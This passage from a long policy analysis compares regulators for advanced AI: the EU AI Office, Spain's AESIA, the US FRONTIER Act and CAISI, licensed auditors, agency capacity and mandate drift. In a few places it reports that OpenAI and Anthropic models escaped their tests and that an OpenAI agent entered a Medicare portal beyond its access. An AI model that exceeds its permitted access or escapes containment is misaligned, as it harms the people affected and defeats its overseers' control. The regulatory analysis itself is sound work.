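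*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported on 6 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or delay them until January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, more than four months after OpenAI had disclosed the breach. That is not slow for the Commission, which opened cases under its law on large online platforms within months but imposed no fines from them in the first year. But developers of advanced AI can release several models in that time.

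The office may also lack authority over the two escapes, because the AI Act exempts research and both happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that legal experts doubt the Act reaches that far. If the experts are right, the office has excellent powers, but they begin too late to cover escapes during testing. The Commission could publish its own reading of the exemption, though a court would not have to accept it.

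### Spain's AESIA

Spain set up the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) before the AI Act existed. A December 2021 budget law provided for the agency, and the government approved its statute in August 2023, as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023) records. Its offices in A Coruña opened in February 2025, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). The bill that sets out its powers to punish companies reached parliament only in June 2026.

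AESIA shares AI supervision with other Spanish authorities. In the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the government explains that it chose a decentralised system because AI systems are too varied for any one body to have all the necessary expertise. AESIA would supervise AI in areas such as employment and education, and in any area the bill doesn't assign to another body. The data protection agency would supervise AI used in border control and biometric identification, the judiciary's governing council would supervise its use in the courts, and product authorities would remain responsible for their products. The bill leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission. Spain's dedicated authority would therefore do much the same job as Germany's telecom regulator.

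AESIA's one distinctive power is to take over AI supervision temporarily when a product authority reports that it lacks the means to do the work. It can also lend technical help to other authorities by agreement, and it would run the national sandbox and serve as the single point of contact. Germany's coordination centre can only advise. The Spanish arrangement should help authorities that lack the means to supervise AI, but only if they are willing to say so.

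AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but it is attached to the digital ministry, and six ministry representatives sit on its governing council. In August 2026 it needed the cabinet's permission to commit about €3 million to contracts and agreements for 2027, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The government cites the AI Act's strict independence requirements as a reason to give the data protection agency oversight of AI used in border control.

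### Two American designs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models and develops evaluation methods but cannot order a developer to do anything. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed two ways to go further. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes their June draft, which would build on CAISI. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes H.R. 9925, a shorter bill they introduced in July, which would give the work to a new official.

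| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | CAISI, under a director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, also chosen by the Secretary |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers | Fees to cover the cost of registering large developers |
| Hiring | Special powers to hire experts and pay them above the usual federal scale | No special powers |
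| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, with a report to the police within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Emergency orders | None | The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules. The first would set the minimum contents of the safety framework that every large developer must publish and follow. The second would govern the licensing of private auditors, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The office would have to consult the public on each set of rules. Within the same 180 days, it would also have to set up a confidential channel for incident reports.

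The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does little to set up the office that would carry out these duties. It establishes the post of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, which leaves the appointment to the Secretary. The official summary lists no section that funds the office or helps it recruit. A new Under Secretary would have to find staff while drafting rules that those staff should be writing. Under the June draft, CAISI would have started with staff who already knew how to test models.

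King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the separation. He wants CAISI to measure what models can do while other officials license and enforce, and he asks Congress to fund CAISI properly. The separation has some merit, since developers may share more with testers who can't punish them. In June, a House committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed both bills and required CAISI to help the Under Secretary, most of the difficulty would disappear.

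After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

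### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the technical work to private companies. Each of the largest developers would hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The auditor would see unredacted records and internal systems, and judge whether the developer's safeguards keep the risk of a catastrophe at an acceptable level. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The audits would also cover models that the developer uses only in-house.

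An auditor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The AI Act has no power that applies so clearly to unreleased models.

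### Delay and duplication

AESIA started slowly partly because it had to wait for the AI Act, which took effect only in August 2024. Countries that relied on existing agencies were late too. Germany rejected a new authority for lack of time and still missed the EU's deadline by almost a year. Legislatures caused much of the delay in both Spain and Germany. Recruiting a new team still takes longer than adding to an existing one, so the FRONTIER Act's 180 days look unrealistic.

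Duplication is harder to avoid. Bassini asks whether an AI authority should enforce privacy law against AI systems, since it may then contradict the data protection authority, but it is unclear what it would do otherwise. He concludes that existing authorities should keep their powers and that the new one should help them cooperate. A clearer answer is to have the new authority oversee the models and leave most uses to the agencies that know them. The FRONTIER Act divides power between federal and state government in roughly this way, since states could still regulate how people use AI. But New York's new office for AI developers could lose much of its work.

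### Capture by a handful of firms

An authority for advanced AI would be particularly vulnerable to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. It would deal with only a few developers, depend on them for information and recruit their former engineers, many of whom would expect to go back. A consumer authority would depend less on good relations with AI companies because it also supervises other businesses, such as airlines and retailers.

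The US Atomic Energy Commission focused on one technology, had plenty of experts, and was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics thought it usually put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split up the agency and gave safety regulation to a new one. A new AI authority would have no older mission to distract it, but that would be little protection if it had to both promote AI and keep it safe.

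In the EU, the Commission's preference for private dialogue makes capture harder for outsiders to notice. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, so it doesn't hear only from the developers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has urged the office to use its powers early, says it should concentrate its roughly 35 enforcement staff on the most capable developers. That is the right priority, but it means a small team will deal constantly with the same few companies.

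The FRONTIER Act moves the danger to the auditors, because each developer would choose its own. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an auditor known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer may also want a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

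The bill does contain safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it approved proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the private auditors were. But the bill would also shield licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Letting the Under Secretary assign an auditor to each developer would be safer.

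### Political control

Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need Senate approval. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice. The Secretary, a politician, could use such orders to punish a developer the president disliked. The bill limits this risk by requiring a written finding and letting the developer challenge the order in court, where judges would see the evidence.

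It does less about a Secretary who refuses to act. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. If the White House favoured the developer, the developer's auditor could report the risk within 72 hours and the Secretary would not have to act. The traditional remedy would have been an independent commission, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss its members too.

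The AI Office is not independent either. After the Commission fined Google in July, President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs, according to The Next Web. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it has to consider the effect on exports such as cars when it decides whether to fine OpenAI.

### When approval regulation works

None of these authorities would approve models as the FDA approves drugs. A developer can release a model in the EU without the AI Office's permission. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and publish reports, but not to wait for a licence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the stricter option, which they call approval regulation, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation, the government requires certain experiments and decides whether to license the product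 based partly or wholly on the results.

The approach requires a product that the regulator can define. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools after approval. The regulator also needs to know roughly which harms to test for. Researchers can count heart attacks in a drug trial, but nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with advanced AI or knows how likely each harm is.

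Carpenter and Ezell see two further difficulties. The risks from an AI model can spread to people who never used it, and responsibility may be split among one company that trains the model, another that adapts it and a third that puts it into a product. They don't rule out approval, however, and expect better tests and experience with other forms of regulation to remove some of the obstacles.

This is a good reason to give an AI authority access to models and incident reports first, and to add approval later for the dangers it has learned to measure. The timing of approval would also matter. The FDA reviews plans for human trials of a new drug before the first volunteer takes it. An AI authority that waited until just before release to review models would miss the stage at which the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of their tests.

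### The Medicare incident under an AI authority

If Australia had set up an AI authority before June 2026 and given it the AI Office's access to models and the duties in the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. This assumes that the breach counted as a "loss of control" of the model, which OpenAI could have disputed. An auditor might also have found earlier that OpenAI monitored its internal agents poorly.

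This authority would have been most useful for testing. Its engineers could have run the same agent with the same access as OpenAI's staff, and tested whether it would look for a way into other portals. Every other kind of agency would have had to borrow people to do this, and the regulator that Australia now plans might have to as well.

Whether a rule applied would have depended on which law the authority enforced. Under the AI Act, OpenAI could have cited the research exemption, as it may still do in the EU. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, so its reporting duty would not have depended on a release.

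Neither law would have helped stop the agent during its hour in the portal. The breach was far too small for an American emergency order, which requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the Commission's urgent measures need a decision that nobody could have made in time. Like a telecom regulator, the authority could only have set conditions in advance, through requirements on the contents of safety frameworks.

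Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a late report can reach $1 million a day, so OpenAI could have been fined up to $26 million for its delay after 15 August. As under New York's law, it could have faced a further penalty for breaking a promise in its published framework. Either breach would have been much easier to prove than a computer crime, since the evidence would mainly have been OpenAI's own promises and the dates in its files.

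## Capacity: staff, skills, money and access

Any supervisor would have needed engineers who understand AI models to find out why OpenAI's agent had looked for a way into the Medicare portal, and only a dedicated AI authority would have already employed them. Supporters of existing agencies think a government can add such engineers to a body that already knows how to inspect companies and win in court. Supporters of a new agency think good engineers will join, and do useful work, only if the agency is organized around their work.

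### How researchers define and measure capacity

An agency can have plenty of staff, money and legal powers and still do poor work. Political scientists therefore often define capacity by results. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, define it as the likelihood that officials can take actions that produce the outcomes they intend. An agency that wants to stop only dangerous models has high capacity if it stops them and allows the rest.

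Nobody can observe this likelihood directly, so researchers measure things related to it. Some count engineers, salaries and computers, which are easy to compare but show little about how well an agency uses them. Others check whether agencies met legal requirements on time. This is a closer measure of performance, although an agency can meet a requirement to file a plan by filing a worthless one.

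*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the policies of seven countries and the EU, partly on whether the responsible institutions could carry them out. It bases each score on an official document, so the scores measure what governments have promised rather than whether enforcement works.

A blind trial would better measure an agency's ability to supervise advanced AI. Independent researchers could give the agency some models with hidden flaws and some without, then count how many flaws it missed and how many sound models it wrongly faulted.

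### Why delegation fails when capacity is low

Politicians also find it harder to control officials who are bad at their jobs. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, concluded that standard principles of delegation no longer hold in that situation. Their companion chapter on legislative performance sets out a similar model step by step.

In that model, a legislature passes a bill that permits a range of outcomes, and a president signs or vetoes it. An official then chooses an action, but the result misses the official's target by a random amount of up to Ω in either direction, so a large Ω means low capacity. If the result lies outside the permitted range, the legislature may notice and impose a penalty. It can see the result but not the official's target.

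Low capacity makes any new policy less valuable, because the results scatter around the target. In the model, the average loss from this scatter is Ω²/6, where Ω is the largest possible error, so doubling Ω quadruples the loss. Low capacity also gives officials less reason to obey the law, because one who tries to comply may miss and be punished anyway, while one who ignores the law may land inside the permitted range by luck.

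This limits what any law can achieve. Suppose the official would prefer a different policy from the one the legislature wants. If the expected penalty is small relative to the possible errors, the furthest a law can move the official from that preference is

π / (θΩ)

Here π is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the legislature catches a breach, and θ is twice the chance that the official's action settles the matter, without the president or the legislature stepping in later. If the possible errors double, the law can move the official only half as far. The legislature could double the penalty to make up for this, but that would also punish honest officials who miss by mistake more harshly.

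Suppose a parliament wants strict checks on models that could help someone make a weapon, but the agency prefers to be lenient with domestic developers. If the agency's tests are unreliable, some dangerous models will get through whether it is strict or lenient, and parliament will struggle to tell whether the agency was lenient or unlucky. Huber and McCarty expect legislatures in this position to pass fewer laws, because the laws are worth less, and to give agencies more freedom in the laws they do pass.

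The 2004 article adds that low capacity can persist because it gives politicians little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or institutions such as the courts, even though good policy depends on both. The formula suggests this is partly because a higher penalty or a small reduction in errors barely extends the law's reach when Ω is large, so the first reforms bring politicians little extra control.

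The chapter's argument is theoretical, and it leaves testing to later work. Its model also assumes that the legislature knows how error-prone its officials are. With advanced AI, the legislature would have to choose a supervisor before anyone knew how often the supervisor's tests would be wrong.

### Why skill matters more than the size of fines

An agency's mistakes also weaken a company's financial incentive to comply. That incentive equals the fine multiplied by the difference between the company's chance of being fined if it breaks a rule and its chance if it obeys. The difference shrinks when the agency misses violations or fines companies that obeyed.

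The example below uses a fine of €15 million and invented error rates. The fine is realistic because the AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | Skilled agency | Unskilled agency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violators it punishes | 60% | 40% |
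| Share of compliant companies it punishes | 10% | 30% |
| Expected fine for breaking the rule | €9 million | €6 million |
| Expected fine for obeying it | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| Financial reason to comply | €7.5 million | €1.5 million |

If compliance costs €5 million, a company that cares only about money will obey the rule under the skilled agency but not under the unskilled one.

Raising the fine is a poor way to make up for an agency's lack of skill. The unskilled agency would need a fine of €75 million to give companies the same €7.5 million incentive to comply. A company that obeyed every rule would then expect to lose €22.5 million to mistaken punishment, and might reasonably stay out of the market. Courts would probably also examine such large fines more closely, and an agency that makes many mistakes would lose more of its cases.

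Increasing the number of inspections helps less than improving their quality. If the unskilled agency inspected twice as many companies, it might punish 80% of violators and 60% of compliant companies, which would raise the financial incentive to comply to €3 million. The skilled agency could halve its inspections and still create an incentive of €3.75 million.

Real companies fear damage to their reputation as well as fines. But the threat of bad publicity also depends on the agency's accuracy, because customers have little reason to shun a punished company if the agency often punishes the innocent.

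An AI supervisor's engineers can easily miss a dangerous ability because they do not know how to draw it out of the model, or fault a safe model because they misread a strange test result.

### How US agencies carried out their AI duties

The United States offers some evidence on whether existing agencies can take on AI work. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) broke two executive orders and an act of Congress down into 45 duties. In October and November 2022, they searched public records for signs that the government had carried out each one, giving the agency the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was ambiguous.

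Agencies had verifiably carried out about 27% of the duties. They had failed to carry out 16% by the deadline, and the public record did not settle the other 58%. Compliance was worst with the act of Congress, where the government met none of the four deadlines. One was for estimating how many AI specialists each agency needed, so the government did not know how large its shortage was.

Each agency with regulatory powers had to publish a plan setting out its legal authority over AI and any rules it was considering. The researchers identified 41 agencies that probably had to publish one, and found plans from five. The Department of Transportation, which includes the regulator for civil aviation, had not published one. About half of federal agencies had also failed to publish a list of their own uses of AI, including some that clearly used it.

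A shortage of experts was only part of the problem. The order was unclear about which agencies had to write a plan, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee, they got no answer. Agencies may also have done some of the work without publishing it. Still, the results were a bad sign for the agencies' ability to test models, which is much harder than writing a plan.

Agencies later improved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that by October 2024, 86% of large agencies had filed the AI plans or declarations that a newer White House memo required, compared with 12% in the earlier study. The two figures cover different documents and groups of agencies, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

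The follow-up also found that agencies had added little new capacity. They had publicly named 80 chief AI officers, 89% of whom already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About two thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI. The rest, excluding the Defense Department, asked for an average of $270,000 for the AI officer's work, enough to hire one or two specialists. The Defense Department asked for $435 million.

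President Trump revoked the executive order behind many of these duties in January 2025, the month the follow-up appeared. Congress's audit office, GAO, still counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, and ten groups that oversee or advise on AI in government. According to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*, the government has since restructured or closed some of its technology units. It also plans to bring in about 1,000 technical experts for limited terms through the US Tech Force programme.

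These studies mostly concern how agencies plan for AI and use it themselves. None measures how well an agency supervises an AI developer.

### Staff, pay and computers

The EU AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, but only 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Others promoted AI research or its use for social good. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in late July.

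That unit and the regulation and compliance unit together have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported an expansion of 38 people, probably the same recruits.

Several experts consider this too few. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. A Pour Demain report, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. For comparison, METR, a private organisation, has 30 staff just to test what AI agents can do on their own.

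Figures for other bodies are patchier, and some describe plans:

| Body | Kind of agency | Latest figures on AI staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | Telecom regulator | 100 full-time posts in a 2025 draft law, according to Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Netherlands) | Data protection authority | Overall budget falls in 2027; no money reserved for AI supervision from 2028 |
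| FTC (United States) | Competition and consumer authority | No separate AI figure; its technologists also work on other matters |
| FDA (United States) | Sectoral regulator | No separate AI figure; its device reviewers also assess products without AI |
| AI Office (EU) | Dedicated AI authority | About 140 staff, 71 of them in the two enforcement units |
| AESIA (Spain) | Dedicated AI authority | About €3 million for contracts and agreements in 2027 |
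| CAISI (United States) | Testing body without enforcement powers | $100 million a year for 2027–2029 in a draft bill |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Testing body without enforcement powers | Senior technical pay of $126,000 to $175,000; priority access to national supercomputers |

Posts at different bodies may involve quite different work. The German staff would also run a sandbox and a help desk for companies, so not all of a 100-person staff would be examining AI systems.

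Pay is a large part of the AI Office's difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues found that it offers senior technical staff a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, so its best-paid specialists earn less than the British institute's lowest-paid ones. METR offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000. Leading AI companies pay their senior experts in Europe $241,000 to $422,000, not counting shares. A supervisor can't match the companies' pay, but it could at least match what other public bodies offer.

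The AI Office also needs computers to test the models on. It is unclear where the Office will get them, and renting from a commercial cloud provider could be risky when the tests involve a dangerous model or sensitive data.

### Adding capacity or building it anew

The American record counts against simply giving oversight of AI to an existing agency. In most cases an official got a second title without any added funding. But the EU's AI Office is new, and it also has trouble recruiting because it must follow the European Commission's ordinary employment rules. Gardhouse and colleagues describe slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities, which have left even leadership posts unfilled.

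The AI Office has still attracted some excellent people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford, and that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. But the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

Existing institutions have the advantage of experience. Christoph points out that the Commission's team for large online platforms had a larger staff and could draw on years of enforcing competition law. The AI Office had fewer staff and less experience when its powers took effect. A new agency can buy computers quickly, but its lawyers will need several cases to learn what evidence courts accept.

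An agency's ability to pay well, hire quickly and use secure computers may matter more than whether it is new. A government could give all three to a team inside a telecom regulator. A better argument for creating a new agency is that specialists work best together. If the EU divided the AI Office's 36 evaluators among its 27 member states, most countries would get one person.

A government should therefore build one strong team to test advanced models and worry less about which agency houses it. Sector regulators can keep supervising how AI is used, with that team's help.

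### When the evaluator misses a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that such a check binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI had three teams, each evaluation took a team 30 days, and the law let developers sell a model 30 days after submitting it. If developers submitted eight models at once, five could go on sale before CAISI had evaluated them. A developer that expected an unwelcome result would also have a reason to submit its model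 when the queue was long.

Deadlines protect companies from a slow agency. Germany's 30-day rule for tests in real conditions may be tolerable for a hiring tool, but not for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Khan suggests funding CAISI properly or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension is the better safeguard, because Congress can't predict how many models developers will submit.

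Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would remove the automatic permission, but it would make the agency's skill at testing even more important. An agency that could block releases but not test models well would block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, and companies would treat its approval as proof of safety.

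More money would not immediately solve all of these problems. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk that a model will escape human control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would have to develop these methods while evaluating models, setting standards and certifying private assessors. New agencies often fall short when they take on several unfamiliar tasks at once.

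### Sharing engineers

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Brussels and the member states are competing to recruit the same people. A jointly run technical centre would end some of that competition and would need only one set of secure computers. Good test results would also help every agency that used them make more accurate decisions, which would improve compliance more than higher fines would.

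But if engineers at the centre missed a flaw, the medical regulator, the bank supervisor and the consumer authority would all miss it. For the most serious risks, a government should therefore have a second laboratory, perhaps in another country, repeat some of the tests.

Each agency would also need a few people of its own who could recognise a technical problem, ask the centre for help and understand the answer. Many American agencies were unable to list the AI they themselves used, and a regulator that knew so little would struggle to ask a useful question. The centre would need a rule for ranking requests, since an urgent warning about an advanced model should be handled before a dispute over a toy.

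### Licensing private auditors

One advantage of licensed private auditors over a public centre is that they can pay market salaries and pass the cost on to AI developers. A government with rigid pay scales could therefore get good engineers to examine models without employing them.

Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist, and CAISI would have to help create the profession before it could license anyone. If five developers each needed an audit team as large as METR's, the teams would need 150 people in total. Many would come from AI companies or from public bodies such as CAISI, leaving those bodies with fewer people to check the auditors.

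The other problem is that the developer hires and pays the auditor. If an auditor as accurate as the skilled agency in the earlier example reported only half of what it found, a developer's financial incentive to comply would fall from €7.5 million to €3.75 million, and outsiders might never notice. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer choose them.

Private assessors make the most sense when the government has more work than it can handle. The United States uses them to check the security of cloud services that federal agencies buy, because there are so many. Only about five companies develop the most advanced models, so Khan thinks government engineers could probably start sooner and stay more independent than private assessors. The workload could grow as developers release more versions and use more models in-house, and Khan accepts that using both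 may then be reasonable.

A sensible division of the work would have government engineers test for the most dangerous abilities, since some of those tests require secret information about weapons. Private auditors could check whether a developer follows its own security and monitoring procedures. The government would still have to repeat a sample of the auditors' work every year to find out which auditors should lose their licences.

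## Mandate drift: what happens when an agency is given AI as an extra task

An agency that hires excellent AI engineers may still assign them to other work. Supporters of creating a new agency fear that a telecom regulator or privacy authority will always put its older work first. Supporters of using existing agencies reply that every agency has several goals, and that a new AI authority would also have to choose among its own.

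### Three kinds of drift

People use "mandate drift" for three complaints. One is that an agency has exceeded the powers its statute gives it, as critics said of the FCC when it looked into overriding state AI laws. A court can settle this complaint by comparing the agency's actions with the statute.

Another complaint is that an agency neglects one of its tasks. Courts can rarely help, because the neglect is usually legal, and outsiders may not notice it.

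The last complaint is that an agency has departed from what legislators want. This can happen even when the agency follows its statute exactly, since the current legislature may disagree with the one that passed the law. An agency can also do what politicians want and still exceed its legal authority. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy carried out the president's instructions, but critics said it went beyond the FTC Act.

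Strict limits on an agency's powers can keep it from expanding its mandate, but they don't stop it from neglecting AI, which is the greater danger when AI is an extra task.

### Why effort goes to work that others can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how neglect can arise without laziness or bad faith. They imagine a worker with two tasks and limited attention, so time spent on one makes time for the other harder to find. The employer cannot observe the worker's effort and can only reward results, but can measure the results of only one task.

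If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker gains by moving time to it from the unmeasured one. The worker will do both only if an extra hour on each brings the same reward. The reward for the unmeasured task is always zero, so when the two tasks compete fully for the worker's time, the bonus for the measured task must also be zero.

When the tasks compete only partly, some bonus may still make sense. In simplified notation, the best bonus is

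(B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. Each extra unit of measured work displaces k units of unmeasured work. R is larger when the measurements are less reliable and when the worker dislikes risk more.

Suppose an extra hour of merger reviews is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of AI safety work. If an hour of safety work is worth 4, the numerator of the formula is 10 − 2 = 8, and a bonus for merger reviews is a good idea. If an hour of safety work is worth 20, the numerator is 10 − 10 = 0, and the best bonus is zero. The employer should therefore reward measured work less when the unmeasured work it displaces is more valuable.

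Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. The model supports a flat salary in such cases, provided teachers are willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

Legislatures can reward and punish agencies even though officials do not earn commissions. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the argument to American agencies. Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget, widen or narrow its jurisdiction, and summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. These tools are less precise than a bonus, but they have a similar effect if Congress bases their use on what it can see. Biber points out that the distortion can arise even when officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure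 that they do and so judges them by visible results.

Much of the existing agencies' work is easy to measure. A telecom regulator can report how many licences it issued, and a data protection authority how many complaints it closed. A competition authority must decide on mergers by legal deadlines, and the companies will complain if it is late. Success in AI safety is harder to measure because it means that a disaster did not happen, and an agency that does nothing can get the same result by luck. An agency head who moves two engineers from testing models to clearing a backlog of complaints will have better figures the next year.

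A dedicated AI authority reduces this problem without removing it. It has no licences or mergers to distract it, but some of its work is still easier to count than the rest. It can report how many information requests it sent and how many safety frameworks it read, but it would find it much harder to show that its engineers had looked hard enough for dangers nobody had thought of.

### Timber and owls

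Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which Congress created to protect water sources and produce timber. In 1960 Congress explicitly added wildlife, recreation and grazing to the agency's goals, and in 1976 it added more specific duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. These goals often conflict, since the agency can't clear-cut a forest and also keep it as wilderness. The agency can easily measure how much timber it produces, but rare animals are hard to count and the value of scenery is a matter of taste.

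The Forest Service nevertheless kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging in the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl and other old-forest species, but the agency was slow to collect information about them. In a 1990 survey, its own employees said it concentrated heavily on timber.

The case fits the theory, but Biber acknowledges that congressional budget committees and President Reagan were also pressing for more timber. The Forest Service may have neglected wildlife partly because of that pressure.

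An agency could solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why it may not try. Some goals cannot be measured at all, and others only at great expense. Agencies also pay less than private employers, so they rely on a clear mission to attract staff, who may have little interest in a task that Congress adds later. A telecom engineer who joined to keep radio networks running, for example, may not want to work on language models.

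### Whether agencies with combined tasks perform worse

After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, commentators blamed regulators that had conflicting missions. Carrigan (2012) tested this explanation on 144 US federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017. He used scores from the White House budget office, which rated more than 1,000 government programmes between 2002 and 2008 on how well they met their goals.

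| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about nine points lower than the rest. The gap was about the same after Carrigan adjusted for budgets and political leanings, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most other combinations of tasks, such as research with grants, were not clearly linked to lower scores.

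But the agencies with combined tasks scored about the same on regulation (49.0) as on everything else (48.2), so Carrigan rejects the common view that such agencies simply neglect regulation. Employees at these agencies were also somewhat less likely to say they clearly understood how their work served the agency's goals, which suggests that confusion was part of the problem.

President George W. Bush's staff gave the scores, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. A difference in leanings as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a gap of about 11 points, more than the drop associated with combining tasks. Carrigan adjusted for this bias, but such a large adjustment leaves some doubt. The scores also measured progress towards stated goals, so they could easily miss neglect of work for which an agency had no good measure. They are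 therefore stronger evidence that combining tasks causes trouble than that it doesn't cause neglect.

Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because some programmes required them to support and restrain the same people or companies. A ministry that both subsidises and inspects AI start-ups is therefore riskier than a telecom regulator that also supervises AI developers, because the telecom regulator mostly deals with two different groups of companies.

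### The offshore drilling regulator

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The rig's regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), collected the government's share of oil and gas revenue, leased seabed to oil companies and enforced safety rules on their rigs. A month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary announced that he would divide MMS into three because its missions conflicted.

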